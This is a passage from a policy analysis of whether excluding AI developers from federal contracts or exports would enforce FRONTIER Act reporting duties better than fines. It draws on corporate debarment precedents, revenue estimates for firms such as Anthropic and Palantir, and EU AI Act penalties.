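In November 2012, two weeks after BP agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter and other crimes over the Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed eleven workers, the EPA suspended the company and many of its affiliates from new federal contracts and oil leases. Existing contracts continued. BP sued in August 2013, and the British government supported it in court. The dispute ended in March 2014 with a five-year agreement that required BP to accept an independent auditor and meet ethics and safety conditions. Less than a week later, BP successfully bid for new leases in the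 Gulf of Mexico.

The suspension probably mattered to BP, because the company sold a lot of fuel to the military and the Gulf was one of its main sources of oil. But federal contracts were a tiny part of its revenue, which was more than $300 billion a year. BP was already paying $4.5 billion to settle the criminal case and a related securities case, so it is hard to say how much of its later reform was due to the suspension.

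Siemens, the German engineering group, avoided US debarment. In December 2008 it admitted accounting offences connected with bribery around the world and paid about $1.6 billion to US and German authorities. It had already replaced most of its top managers and spent heavily on an internal investigation, and the US Defense Logistics Agency decided that it was still a responsible contractor. But in a 2009 settlement with the World Bank, Siemens agreed not to bid for the bank's projects for two years and to pay $100 million towards anti-corruption work over 15 years.

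The World Bank has imposed much longer exclusions on other large companies. In 2013 it barred SNC-Lavalin, a Canadian engineering company, and more than 100 affiliates from its projects for up to ten years over misconduct in Bangladesh and Cambodia. The parent group stayed in business. The bank could be firmer than a national agency partly because it did not depend on SNC-Lavalin for any particular project and other engineering companies could replace it.

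Pfizer faced a more serious threat than any of these companies. Under federal law, a company convicted of health-care fraud must lose access to Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, for at least five years. In September 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion over illegal marketing of the painkiller Bextra and other drugs. But only a subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company, Inc., pleaded guilty and was excluded. CNN reported in 2010 that the subsidiary was a shell company that had never sold a drug. Prosecutors accepted the arrangement because they feared that excluding Pfizer would harm patients and eliminate thousands of jobs.

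Congress had given officials no discretion over exclusion, so prosecutors and Pfizer chose which part of the company would be convicted. Prosecutors had good reason to do this, since excluding Pfizer would have hurt patients who had done nothing wrong. But the mandatory ban had almost no effect on the company it was supposed to deter, except perhaps as a threat during negotiations.

### Does a conviction destroy a company?

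Officials who hesitate to punish large companies often have Arthur Andersen in mind. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 28,000 employees in the United States. In March 2002 prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice by shredding documents about its audit client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed in a fraud. The General Services Administration suspended Andersen from new federal contracts the same month. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but little of the firm remained by then.

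Andersen's collapse gives only limited support to the popular view that an indictment or a debarment can be a corporate "death penalty". Many clients had left before the verdict, and the Enron scandal might have ruined Andersen anyway. Auditors are also unusually vulnerable. Companies pay for an auditor's signature because investors trust it, whereas customers who buy a chatbot or oil mainly want the product. In addition, the SEC does not let a convicted firm audit public companies.

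In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a criminal conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none. This is good evidence that a conviction seldom destroys a large company, but weaker evidence that convictions are harmless, because prosecutors may have settled with the companies most likely to collapse and convicted the sturdier ones.

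Small companies have more reason than large ones to fear exclusion. Robbins wrote that many of them fail after suspension or debarment. A large company is usually more diversified, can borrow more easily and has more time to negotiate.

### Is debarment supposed to punish?

The phrase "too big to debar" comes from a law review article, *FCPA Sanctions* (Stevenson and Wagoner, 2011). The article argued that fines for foreign bribery were a tiny fraction of what companies could earn from government contracts and that the chance of getting caught was low, so fines alone would never deter large companies. It argued that debarment would deter them, but that the government depended too much on its largest contractors to debar them.

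Their main example was BAE Systems, a British arms manufacturer. On 1 March 2010 it paid about $400 million in fines over corrupt practices abroad. In the following year, the US government awarded it contracts worth more than $6 billion, about fifteen times the fine. At a 10 per cent profit, those contracts would have earned BAE $600 million, more than the fine. According to POGO's *New Podcast*, agencies had at that time never excluded an entire company for violating the FCPA.

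Stevenson and Wagoner concluded that the government should buy from more companies. Prosecutors could then credibly threaten a supplier with debarment, because agencies could buy from its competitors instead.

Tillipman (2012), in *A House of Cards Falls*, replied that they had misunderstood the purpose of debarment, which the rules allow only to protect the government. On this view, the system is working as intended when a reformed company stays eligible. An administrative agreement can secure the reforms, and the government keeps a supplier.

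Tillipman is right about the law, but *A House of Cards Falls* does not remove the practical problem that officials may accept promises of reform more readily from a company the government cannot replace. They may not admit this even privately. There seems to be no good comparison of repeat offences by companies that signed agreements and companies that were debarred, so it is unclear whether agreements prevent repeat offences as well as debarment does.

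Congress could change the purpose of the sanction. In 2010 the House passed a bill requiring debarment for foreign bribery, but the Senate never acted on it. *Mandatory Debarment for FCPA Violations?*, by Sheppard Mullin, a law firm that advises contractors, called the idea "completely wrong-headed" because debarment is a severe, forward-looking remedy. That is a good objection to automatic debarment for an offence that may have ended years ago, but a weaker one to barring a company that is still refusing to file a required report.

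Another option is to exclude only part of a company. The Air Force did this to Boeing, and the Global Anticorruption Blog discussed proposals for partial or gradual debarment as a way around the "too big to debar" problem. A partial ban is easier to impose because the government keeps most of its supplies, but for the same reason it may not hurt the company enough to change its behavior.

### How dependent are agencies on a few AI developers?

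At present, agencies can replace a chatbot more easily than the Air Force could replace a rocket. The Defense Department had signed similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it could turn to them when it excluded Anthropic in 2026. The speed of that exclusion is evidence against the idea that leading AI developers are too important to exclude. But the six-month phase-out suggests that some military systems and staff relied on Claude.

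Dependence could grow quickly. A department that builds its software around one model has to retest it when it switches, and staff may have learned to work around the old model's faults. If the replacement is noticeably worse, commanders and agency heads will ask for waivers. Stevenson and Wagoner's advice to keep several suppliers would be sensible even without a reporting law. Using several costs more than relying on one, but an agency that already runs two models can stop using one in days.

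Excluding a technology group that sells more than AI would be much harder. Some of the companies likely to fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier also supply the government with cloud computing, email or office software. No sensible official would shut down a department's email because the company's AI laboratory had missed a registration. The official would probably exclude only the AI business, as the Air Force excluded only Boeing's rocket units. An independent laboratory that sold only AI could lose all its new federal work for the same missed registration.

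The case of Pfizer's subsidiary suggests that corporate structure can weaken an exclusion. An AI group could train its models in one company and sell them to the government through another. If the training company failed to register, agencies might exclude it but keep buying from the sales company, because a debarment covers affiliates only if the official names them. A law could prevent this by barring agencies from buying any model whose developer is not registered, whoever sells it.

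Exclusion usually falls on small companies, but that would matter less for registration, which the FRONTIER Act requires only from large developers. Small developers would still have to report critical safety incidents. An official who wanted to look active without causing trouble would find it easiest to target a start-up that had missed the 72-hour deadline, although a larger developer's failure to report might be far more dangerous.

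The Commerce Department would hold the registrations, but it has little experience with suspension and debarment. In fiscal 2023 it took only seven actions by the official count (two suspensions, three proposed debarments and two debarments), while the Defense Department took 590. Commerce would probably do better to refer a serious case to an agency that buys a lot of AI and has experienced debarring officials, unless that agency was the customer most dependent on the developer.

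Low exclusion numbers would be less worrying for a filing rule than they are for fraud. Officials can see a registration form the same day a developer files it, but they may need years to find out whether a fraudulent contractor they let off in return for promises has changed. If every developer registered after receiving a pre-notice letter, the government would have what it wanted without excluding anyone. The threat still has to be believable, and IBM's week-long suspension is probably a better model than a three-year ban. Officials would be more willing to impose a short exclusion that ended when the developer filed, even on a company whose products they used every day.

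## Do these sanctions grow with company size better than fines do?

Exclusion may work better than a fine against very large companies, depending on how much they sell to the government. A maximum fine is a fixed number of dollars, so it matters less as a company grows, while the company's government sales may grow along with the rest of its business. But the largest independent AI developer with public accounts seems to sell very little to the government.

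### The basic sum

A company that stays in breach for a year owes at most 365 times the maximum daily fine, whatever its revenue. For the FRONTIER Act's ordinary reporting duties, the maximum is $1 million a day, or $365 million a year.

Exclusion costs a company the profit on the government work it loses. That annual loss is roughly g × m × R, where R is the company's annual revenue, g is the share of that revenue that comes from the government, and m is the profit margin on the government work. The companies in this table are invented.

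| Revenue | Government share | Profit margin | Maximum fine for a year | Loss from a year's exclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 million | 1% | 50% | $365 million (73% of revenue) | $2.5 million (0.5%) |
| $50 billion | 1% | 50% | $365 million (0.73%) | $250 million (0.5%) |
| $200 billion | 5% | 40% | $365 million (0.18%) | $4 billion (2%) |

The first two companies lose the same share of their revenue if the government excludes them, although one is a hundred times larger. The maximum fine could ruin the small company but would barely affect the large one. A court would probably fine the small company far less than the maximum, so the main weakness of a capped fine is that a court cannot fine the large company enough.

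Even so, the $50 billion company would lose less from exclusion than from the maximum fine. Exclusion would be the heavier sanction only if the company earned more than about 1.5 per cent of its revenue from the government. The $200 billion company would lose eleven times the fine, but mostly because the example assumes that it earns 5 per cent of its revenue from the government. If that share were 0.1 per cent, it would lose $80 million.

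### What real companies would lose

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and businesses, is near the top of the range. US government customers paid it about $1.86 billion in 2025, or 41 per cent of its revenue. At its operating margin of about 32 per cent, losing that work for a year would have cost it roughly $590 million in operating profit. The loss would probably have been higher, because Palantir would still have had to pay for its offices and research.

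But Palantir mostly connects other companies' models to its customers' data, so it is an unlikely target for a rule about frontier training. It is also becoming less dependent on the government. Its revenue rose 96 per cent to $2.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*), and its sales to US businesses have overtaken those to the US government (Dina, 2026, *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*).

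Microsoft does not publish its federal sales. In the year to June 2025 it had revenue of $281.7 billion and an operating margin of about 46 per cent. At that margin, exclusion would cost it more than $365 million a year if agencies bought more than about $800 million from it, which is less than 0.3 per cent of its revenue. Agencies almost certainly buy more than that. The General Services Administration estimated in September 2025 that a new agreement with Microsoft could save them about $3 billion in its first year, which suggests that they spend several billion dollars. However, most of that money probably pays for email, office software and cloud computing. If an official excluded only Microsoft's AI products, as the Air Force once excluded only Boeing's rocket units, the loss could easily be smaller than the fine.

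Anthropic is the best test case, because it trains frontier models and published its accounts in October 2026 before a planned stock market listing. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is $184 million a day, so the FRONTIER Act's maximum daily fine would equal about eight minutes of sales, and the $10,000 daily penalty for not registering would equal about five seconds.

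The best figures on Anthropic's government business are from March, when its executives were trying to persuade a court to block the Pentagon's exclusion of the company. Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation* reports that they expected annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of continuing contracts) from the public sector to exceed $500 million in 2026. More than $150 million a year was tied to existing and expected Defense Department contracts.

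Four quarters like the third would bring in $67.8 billion, so $500 million would be about 0.7 per cent of revenue. The profit margin is harder to estimate. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, puts spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.86 billion in the quarter. If all of that went on serving customers, about 42 cents of each dollar of sales would be left. Sacra warns that some of it did not, so the margin could be higher, but Anthropic also has other costs of serving customers, which would lower the margin.

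At 42 per cent, losing the whole $500 million would cost Anthropic about $210 million a year, and losing only the Defense Department work would cost about $63 million. The larger loss is about 58 times the FRONTIER Act's penalty for a year without registration, but less than the maximum fine of $365 million. A lawmaker who wanted to strengthen the registration duty could therefore make the penalty much heavier by adding a contract ban, or heavier still by raising the daily fine to $1 million.

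Anthropic might lose even less than this, because it is short of computing power. It spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, which its filing described as significantly more expensive than capacity under its long contracts. If agencies stopped using Claude, the company could rent less of this capacity or sell the freed capacity to someone else. An excluded software company with idle servers could not offset its losses this way.

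A company's dependence on government sales can also change faster than Congress can rewrite a law. In the first quarter Anthropic's revenue was $4.73 billion. At that rate, $500 million would have been 2.6 per cent of a year's sales, nearly four times its share by the third quarter. The share could rise again, since Republic World reports that the company had projected several billion dollars of public-sector business within five years. But a sanction that depends on government sales could weaken between the time Congress passes it and the time an official first wants to use it.

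Direct contracts also don't show all of a developer's exposure. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). An agency that uses Claude through its existing cloud contract may look like a customer of the cloud company. Officials would have to trace purchases through resellers to estimate g properly.

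Some developers have no federal sales to lose. Safe Superintelligence, an AI laboratory, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. Excluding it from federal contracts would cost it nothing, however large its next training run, but a year of maximum fines would take about an eighth of the money it had raised.

### How soon, and how likely?

The formula counts all government revenue as lost from the first day, but debarment normally leaves existing contracts in place. If a company's contracts each last a year and come up for renewal evenly through the year, it would lose about half of g × m × R in the first year and the full amount only after that. Based on its 2025 figures, Palantir would then lose about $295 million in the first year, less than the maximum fine. The loss would come sooner where agencies pay by usage, because debarment also limits new orders.

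Under this pattern, a company that registered after two months would lose almost nothing. Exclusion therefore works best as a threat against a company that expects to stay unregistered for a long time, whereas a daily fine applies at its full rate from the first day.

The loss must also be multiplied by q, the probability that the government would carry out the sanction. Evidence from defence contracting suggests that q may be lower for suppliers that agencies cannot easily replace. Suppose two companies, one with revenue of $2 billion and the other with $200 billion, each earn 5 per cent of their revenue from the government at a 40 per cent margin. Suppose also that officials would exclude the smaller company half the time and the larger company one time in fifty.

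The smaller company would face an expected loss of $20 million, or 1 per cent of its revenue, and the larger one $80 million, or 0.04 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but they show how easily officials' reluctance to exclude large companies can cancel the advantage of a sanction that grows with size. If the $200 billion company were certain to pay the maximum fine, officials would have to exclude it more than 9 per cent of the time for exclusion to be the stronger deterrent. Fines are not certain either, so the chance of exclusion should be compared with the chance of a fine. The chance of detecting the missing report affects both equally.

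The government's dependence on a company lowers q, and this is different from the company's dependence on the government. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude, though it probably supplied less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at the time. Officials can most easily exclude a company from which they buy little, and such a company usually loses little. When agencies buy a lot from a company, excluding it would hurt the company more but would also hurt the agencies. So q tends to fall as g rises.

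The exclusion of Anthropic is a partial exception, but it came out of an angry public dispute, and officials may be less willing to accept the same disruption over an unfiled report.

### Customers outside government

Private customers may leave an excluded company as well. If s is the share of private revenue that the company loses, its expected annual loss becomes:

q × m × R × [g + s × (1 − g)]

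For a company like Anthropic, losing private customers matters more than losing government ones. At its third-quarter rate of sales and a 42 per cent margin, losing 1 per cent of its private business would cost about $280 million a year, more than losing all the public-sector revenue it expected in March.

Anthropic's court filings contain some early evidence of losses beyond its Defense Department revenue. Republic World reports that the partner that switched models for its Food and Drug Administration work took away more than $100 million in expected sales. The dispute also disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million in total with financial institutions. Another customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company cut a $10 million contract in half. Together these come to about $300 million, twice the annual Defense Department revenue at risk. But the total mixes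 possible sales with signed contracts, and Anthropic may have recovered some of it. Anthropic also had a strong incentive to give the court its most alarming examples.

Anthropic's later accounts suggest that few customers left for good. Revenue grew 47 per cent between the second and third quarters, while the Pentagon's narrower exclusion was still in force. The company could have grown faster without the dispute, so this does not prove that s was zero. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic still warned investors in its October filing of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and said customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Such a warning is weak evidence of an actual loss, since companies list many risks to protect themselves from lawsuits.

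Hegseth's wider ban on dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, which Judge Lin blocked, could have had a far greater effect. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military. If the ban had forced them to choose between those sales and Claude, and they had stopped offering Claude, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue would have been in doubt. At the third-quarter rate, half would be about $34 billion a year in sales and $14 billion after computing costs, although many customers would have switched to buying directly from Anthropic. A lawful exclusion for failing to report would leave contractors free to use Claude in their private work.

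Private customers would also have less reason to worry about a missing registration than about a national security label. A bank will probably do nothing if it reads that its AI supplier filed a form late, but it will want to know more if it reads that the supplier may sabotage military systems. Spillover could be larger if the developer had hidden a serious incident, but customers would then be reacting to the incident and might leave even if the government imposed only a fine.

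Investors could impose a much larger cost than customers. Nolan's October report on the listing documents said that Anthropic was expected to seek a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. A 1 per cent fall in that valuation would wipe out $15 billion to $20 billion, at least 41 times the maximum annual fine of $365 million. A company preparing to sell shares therefore has a strong reason to avoid a public sanction, but it could also have a strong reason to conceal an incident that would frighten investors. Neither the fine nor the loss of $210 million in profit from government sales would do much to reduce that incentive to conceal.

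### The same sum for exports

For export sanctions, the annual loss is about x × m × R, where x replaces g and is the share of revenue that depends on US export permission. This loss can be much larger than the loss from government contracts, because a company may sell to customers in dozens of countries, while the US government is a single customer.

In the year to January 2025, for example, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, made $17.1 billion in sales, 13 per cent of its revenue, in China including Hong Kong. At its overall operating margin of 62 per cent, losing those sales for a year would have cost it about $10.7 billion in operating profit, or 29 times the FRONTIER Act's maximum annual fine.

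In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The company took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20 chips that quarter. The government imposed the requirement on security grounds and did not accuse Nvidia of breaking a rule. In July the government told the company that it would grant licences.

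Nvidia mainly sells chips, so its losses are a poor guide to what an AI developer would lose. For a developer, x depends on whether a foreign customer's use of a model on an American server counts as an export, which is unsettled. If it does, x could be very large. Suppose 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from foreign users (an invented figure). At the third-quarter rate, a ban on serving them would cost it about $11 billion a year in profit, or $560 million over 18 days. If remote use is not an export, x might be close to zero for a developer that keeps its computers in the United States.

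The actual 18-day shutdown in June 2026 left Anthropic's older models on sale, so it must have cost far less than $560 million. The company's revenue was $5.4 billion higher in the next quarter. Observers worried more about the government's power to order another shutdown than about the lost sales. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), published four days after the order, treated the government's ability to shut the company down as a risk to its planned share sale.

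The government has not kept this kind of export restriction in place for long. It lifted ZTE's denial order and changed its position on the H20, each after about three months, and it withdrew the Anthropic controls after 18 days. Agencies do not lose a supplier when a company stops exporting, as they can when they exclude one from contracts, but foreign customers, trade negotiations and domestic jobs can make officials as reluctant as a shortage of suppliers does. A calculation based on a full year therefore overstates what a large company should expect to lose.

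### Fines set as a share of revenue

A legislature can make a fine grow with company size by setting it as a percentage of revenue, as the European Union did in its AI Act. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage determines the maximum once revenue passes €500 million.

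The EU also has the kind of reporting duty that US law lacks. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual US threshold, is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that the model will meet it, so the duty can apply before training ends. It covers companies that put models on the EU market, wherever they train them. A developer in Texas can therefore be required to notify the Commission about a model that it does not have to report to the US government.

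The Commission's power to impose these fines began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply. There seems to be no public record of a fine on a model provider so far. This is unsurprising after four months, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and let it reply. It is therefore unknown how the Commission will treat a late notice.

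In the next table, the 3 per cent column applies the EU percentage to each company's worldwide revenue. The fine column is for a company that broke one of the FRONTIER Act's ordinary reporting duties for a year.

| Company | Year's exclusion from US government work | Maximum US fine for a year | 3% of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Palantir, 2025 | About $590 million | $365 million | $134 million |
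| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | About $1.3 billion for each 1% of revenue from agencies | $365 million | $8.5 billion |
| Anthropic, at its third-quarter 2026 rate | About $210 million | $365 million | $2 billion |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2025 | Nothing | $365 million | Nothing, but the €15 million minimum ceiling would apply |

At a profit margin of 40 per cent, a year's exclusion costs a company more than 3 per cent of revenue only if the government accounts for more than 7.5 per cent of its sales. Palantir is well above that share. Anthropic is far below it, and Microsoft probably is too. A European-style fine of up to 3 per cent of revenue would therefore usually allow a heavier penalty for companies that train frontier models, and the maximum would grow in step with revenue. It would also apply to a company that sold nothing to the government.

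However, a percentage ceiling allows large fines without requiring them, and actual fines can be far below it. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law with a ceiling of 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. Each fine was less than 0.2 per cent of the company's turnover. Ireland's privacy regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, about 1 per cent of turnover, under a law with a 4 per cent ceiling. At 0.15 per cent, a company with Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales would pay about $100 million, well below the US maximum for a year.

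Political pressure can also limit fines. After the European Commission fined Google nearly €3 billion in an advertising case in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation. Regulators may therefore be less likely to use their full power against larger companies, whether through fines or exclusion. But fining a company, unlike excluding it, does not require finding another supplier.

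Revenue can also be a poor measure of a developer's size. The AI Act uses the previous year's turnover, so a fine on Anthropic in 2026 would be capped at about $138 million, based on 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion. If its sales in the last quarter of 2026 only match those in the third, the cap for a fine in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion, or eleven times as much. A developer expecting such growth would therefore face a lower cap if it were fined early. A laboratory with billions in funding but no sales would face a cap of only €15 million.

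A fine based on the cost of training would avoid both problems. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations, where a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat. At the earlier illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, the unregistered run of 3 × 10^26 operations would cost about $250 million, so the first penalty could reach $25 million. The maximum would grow with the training run and not with the company, so a start-up and a giant that trained the same model would face the same limit, which makes sense if the danger comes from the model. But the government would need to know how much computing power the developer had used, which is the information the developer has withheld.

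### Is there still a case for exclusion?

Exclusion may have a legal advantage over percentage fines in the United States, where the Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. The leading case, *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), concerned a failure to report. A man tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it. The money was lawful, and he was taking it abroad to repay a debt. The government wanted to keep all of it, but the Supreme Court held that this was grossly disproportional to an offence that had caused little harm.

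A developer fined $2 billion for an unfiled registration would cite that decision. The Supreme Court has not settled whether the clause protects companies, and the government could reply that an undisclosed frontier model is far more dangerous than undeclared cash. A contract ban would be harder to attack on this ground, because the company would pay the government nothing. But this advantage is limited to very large penalties, since even at $1 million a day, a year's fine for not registering would be a small fraction of a large developer's revenue.

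A rich company may treat a fine as the price of secrecy, whereas it cannot pay to escape exclusion. But a daily fine also continues until the company files, and a company that can afford to ignore $1 million a day can probably afford to lose its government customers. Both sanctions are small compared with the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit that, according to Sacra, Anthropic had at the end of September.

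Most companies will not weigh the penalty against the benefit of not registering, because the form costs almost nothing to complete. Even a modest penalty should persuade a company that forgot the form to file it. A penalty that grows with company size matters more for duties that could be expensive to obey, such as reporting a dangerous incident just before a product launch. But automatic exclusion is a poor fit for those urgent reports, as the SEC's exemption for similar ones suggests.

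An injunction halting work on the model would probably be stronger than any of these sanctions against a developer that deliberately refuses to file, because the cost of a delay grows with the company. Anthropic's sales rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a halt had set that growth back by a month, the company would have lost about $1.8 billion in sales in the third quarter alone, and more in later quarters. Not all of its growth came from new models, so the actual loss would be lower. An injunction would also hurt a developer with no government customers, and agencies could keep using the developer's existing products.

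## How would a law have to be written for such a sanction to work?

Congress would probably have to write the sanction into a statute. Under today's debarment rules, an official would have to rely on a catch-all clause, and a president who imposed the sanction without Congress might lose in court. The FRONTIER Act is the obvious place for it, but using the sanction to enforce the Act's registration duty would accomplish little, because a registered developer does not have to tell the government what it is training.

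Suppose Congress adds two provisions to the Act. One requires every large developer to file a quarterly return listing the training runs above 10^26 operations it has started, or stating that it has started none. The other makes a developer ineligible for federal contracts while its registration or a return is missing. Urgent reports of critical safety incidents would not affect eligibility, in line with the SEC's exemption for similar reports.

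### Should exclusion be automatic?

If the law imposes the sanction automatically, the developer can predict the result, and an agency cannot spare a supplier it depends on or single out one it dislikes. But an automatic rule treats a developer whose emailed report was lost the same as one that refused to report, and people find ways around sanctions they think are too harsh, as prosecutors did when a conviction would have excluded Pfizer from Medicare.

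A discretionary rule lets an official fit the response to the conduct. But officials may do nothing about the companies that matter most, and any company they exclude can complain of unfair treatment.

It makes sense for the statute to impose the sanction automatically when no return is on file, since checking that takes no judgement. Deciding whether a return is false takes evidence and a hearing, so an official or a judge has to do it.

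### Does the government have to prove intent?

A rule that punished only knowing failures would be fairer, since companies could easily miscount. A developer might cross the Act's computing threshold during fine-tuning, weeks after it thought training had ended. The size tests cover the previous 36 months and are reapplied on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company could become a large developer without noticing. However, the government would need emails and witnesses to prove what a company knew, so enforcing a simple filing rule would be like bringing a fraud case.

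A written warning avoids most of this problem. The statute could cover any missing return, but only after the Commerce Department had sent a notice and 30 days had passed. A company that stays silent after that knows it is in breach. A late return is much less urgent than a catastrophe, and even before a provisional emergency order, the Act already requires notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent.

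Companies would learn from the grace period that the real deadline is a month later than the official one, but this matters little for a quarterly return. The statute should also require Commerce to write on the same day to every company that has not filed, so that officials cannot choose which ones to warn. Commerce cannot write to a company it does not know about, so each bidder should have to give its registration number or sign a statement that it does not need one.

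### Which contracts, and which companies?

A ban on new contracts costs a developer little in the first few months. Cutting off existing ones would put pressure on it at once, but would hurt the agency just as quickly. Even the Pentagon, during an angry dispute, gave itself six months to phase out Claude. A reasonable compromise would let agencies receive the work they have already ordered but bar them from placing new orders or extending contracts, and would require them to plan for a replacement if the return were still missing after 90 days.

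The statute would also have to say that it covers commercial products and services. Otherwise regulators might exempt them, as they did with the bar on contractors that fail to file their reports on veterans, and the sanction would not cover most sales of AI models.

Excluding a whole corporate group would put pressure on the people who control the laboratory, but it would also cut off unrelated products such as email, which would make waivers almost certain. Excluding a single unit would disrupt agencies less but would be easy to evade through a sales subsidiary. The ban could instead cover any model whose developer had not filed a required return, whoever sold it. A group that sold the government mostly email and cloud storage would then lose little, so Congress might want a wider ban for false returns.

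A wider ban would need a better definition of an affiliate than the one in the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives. That definition covers an entity that controls another, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it "through an intermediary". Such definitions usually cover control "directly, or indirectly through" an intermediary, but the bill leaves out direct control. Under a literal reading, a parent that directly owned a laboratory would not be its affiliate, though a court might read the words more broadly. The same definition determines whose revenue and spending count towards the size tests, so the gap could also let a laboratory with a rich parent avoid registering.

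### Waivers, release and court review

Some agency will eventually need a waiver. Publishing waivers would let Congress see which agencies cannot replace a supplier, and would make it harder to reserve waivers for favoured companies. But the supplier would also learn that the agency cannot do without it, which would weaken the agency's position in the next price negotiation, and an adversary might learn which model a military system uses.

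The Act's rules on emergency orders could be a model for a compromise. The Secretary of Commerce must publish final orders, but may redact them for security reasons, and must send Congress a copy of every order within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. Waivers could work the same way, so an agency head who wanted to keep buying would have to sign a new one every 90 days.

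If ineligibility ended on the day the developer filed, the developer would always have a reason to file right away. The rule would also look preventive rather than punitive, which helped the law tying student aid to draft registration survive in court. But it would do little to make developers file on time, so Congress could set a minimum period of ineligibility for repeat offenders, such as 90 days for a second ignored notice within three years. That period should be short, because courts would look harder at a ban that filing could not end.

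Court review before exclusion would let a company delay a dispute about one form for months, but if review came only afterwards, a wrongly excluded company could permanently lose a contract. Under the Act, a developer has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional emergency order, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. Lawsuits over emergency orders go to the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days, and the order normally stays in force meanwhile. That timetable would suit a missing return, where the only real questions are whether the law covers the company and whether the form arrived. An agency could also hold an award open for a few days while Commerce checked its records.

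### One developer, three failures

The developer from the earlier examples has a chatbot contract that brings in about $1 million of orders a month, and it has bid for a $10 million contract at another agency. Returns are due on the last day of the month after each quarter. We assume that a missing or false return carries the Act's general penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The developer files a return on 10 May, ten days late, because the employee responsible has left. It then misses the 31 July deadline, receives a notice on 5 August and files on 29 September, 60 days late. In November it starts a run of 3 × 10^26 operations that it wants to keep secret from competitors, and on 31 January it files a return stating that it has started none. A year later, a former employee tells Commerce about the run.

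| Failure | Automatic rule | Discretionary rule | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten days late | No exclusion, because the return arrives within the 30 days | Almost certainly nothing, perhaps a letter | $10 million |
| Sixty days late, after notice | Ineligible from 5 to 29 September | Anything from a warning to a proposed debarment, depending on the official | $60 million |
| Run hidden for a year | Nothing, because a return is on file | Proposed debarment, probably followed by exclusion for up to three years or a monitored agreement | $365 million |

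The automatic rule handles the late returns well. The developer loses nothing for an honest slip, and ignoring the notice costs it about $800,000 in delayed orders. It also loses the $10 million contract if the agency makes its award in those 24 days. That luck is a flaw, because a company with no bids pending would lose little from the same exclusion. But the exclusion would last 24 days whether officials admired the company or detested it.

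A discretionary rule makes it much harder to predict what will happen to a company that ignores a notice. An official at an agency that relies on the company's chatbot would probably accept an apology, while one who had just read the chief executive's criticism of the government might send a notice of proposed debarment, which excludes the company immediately.

The automatic rule would miss the hidden run, because a computer checking for missing returns would count the false return as filed. A law that punished only missing returns would even reward lying, since a developer that admitted it was not ready to report would lose its eligibility, while one that filed a false return would keep it. Congress would need a separate provision for knowingly false returns. Commerce could make the finding after a hearing, and the statute could set the exclusion at one year, or less if the developer confessed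 before it was caught. At its current rate of orders, this developer would lose $12 million in sales during a one-year exclusion.

In all three cases the maximum fine is far larger than the lost government business, although a court would be unlikely to impose the maximum for an honest mistake. For a developer that sells so little to the government, the contract ban mainly makes the punishment faster and more public.

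### Would section 8 of the FRONTIER Act block exclusion?

Under Section 8, the federal government, including the president, may take certain actions against a frontier model only through emergency orders. The clause covers an action if it has the purpose or effect of "suspending, restricting, conditioning, or otherwise limiting" the model's development, deployment or internal use, and if officials took it, "in whole or in substantial part", because they think the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

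A contract ban might well meet the condition about limiting a model, because the Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and an agency is a third party. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the clause as covering federal actors who "restrict a frontier model", which sounds narrower, but the bill's text would prevail.

The ban would not meet the condition about motive as long as officials excluded the developer for not filing, because failing to file breaks the law whether or not the model is dangerous. On the most natural reading, section 8 would therefore not stop agencies from excluding a developer for failing to report.

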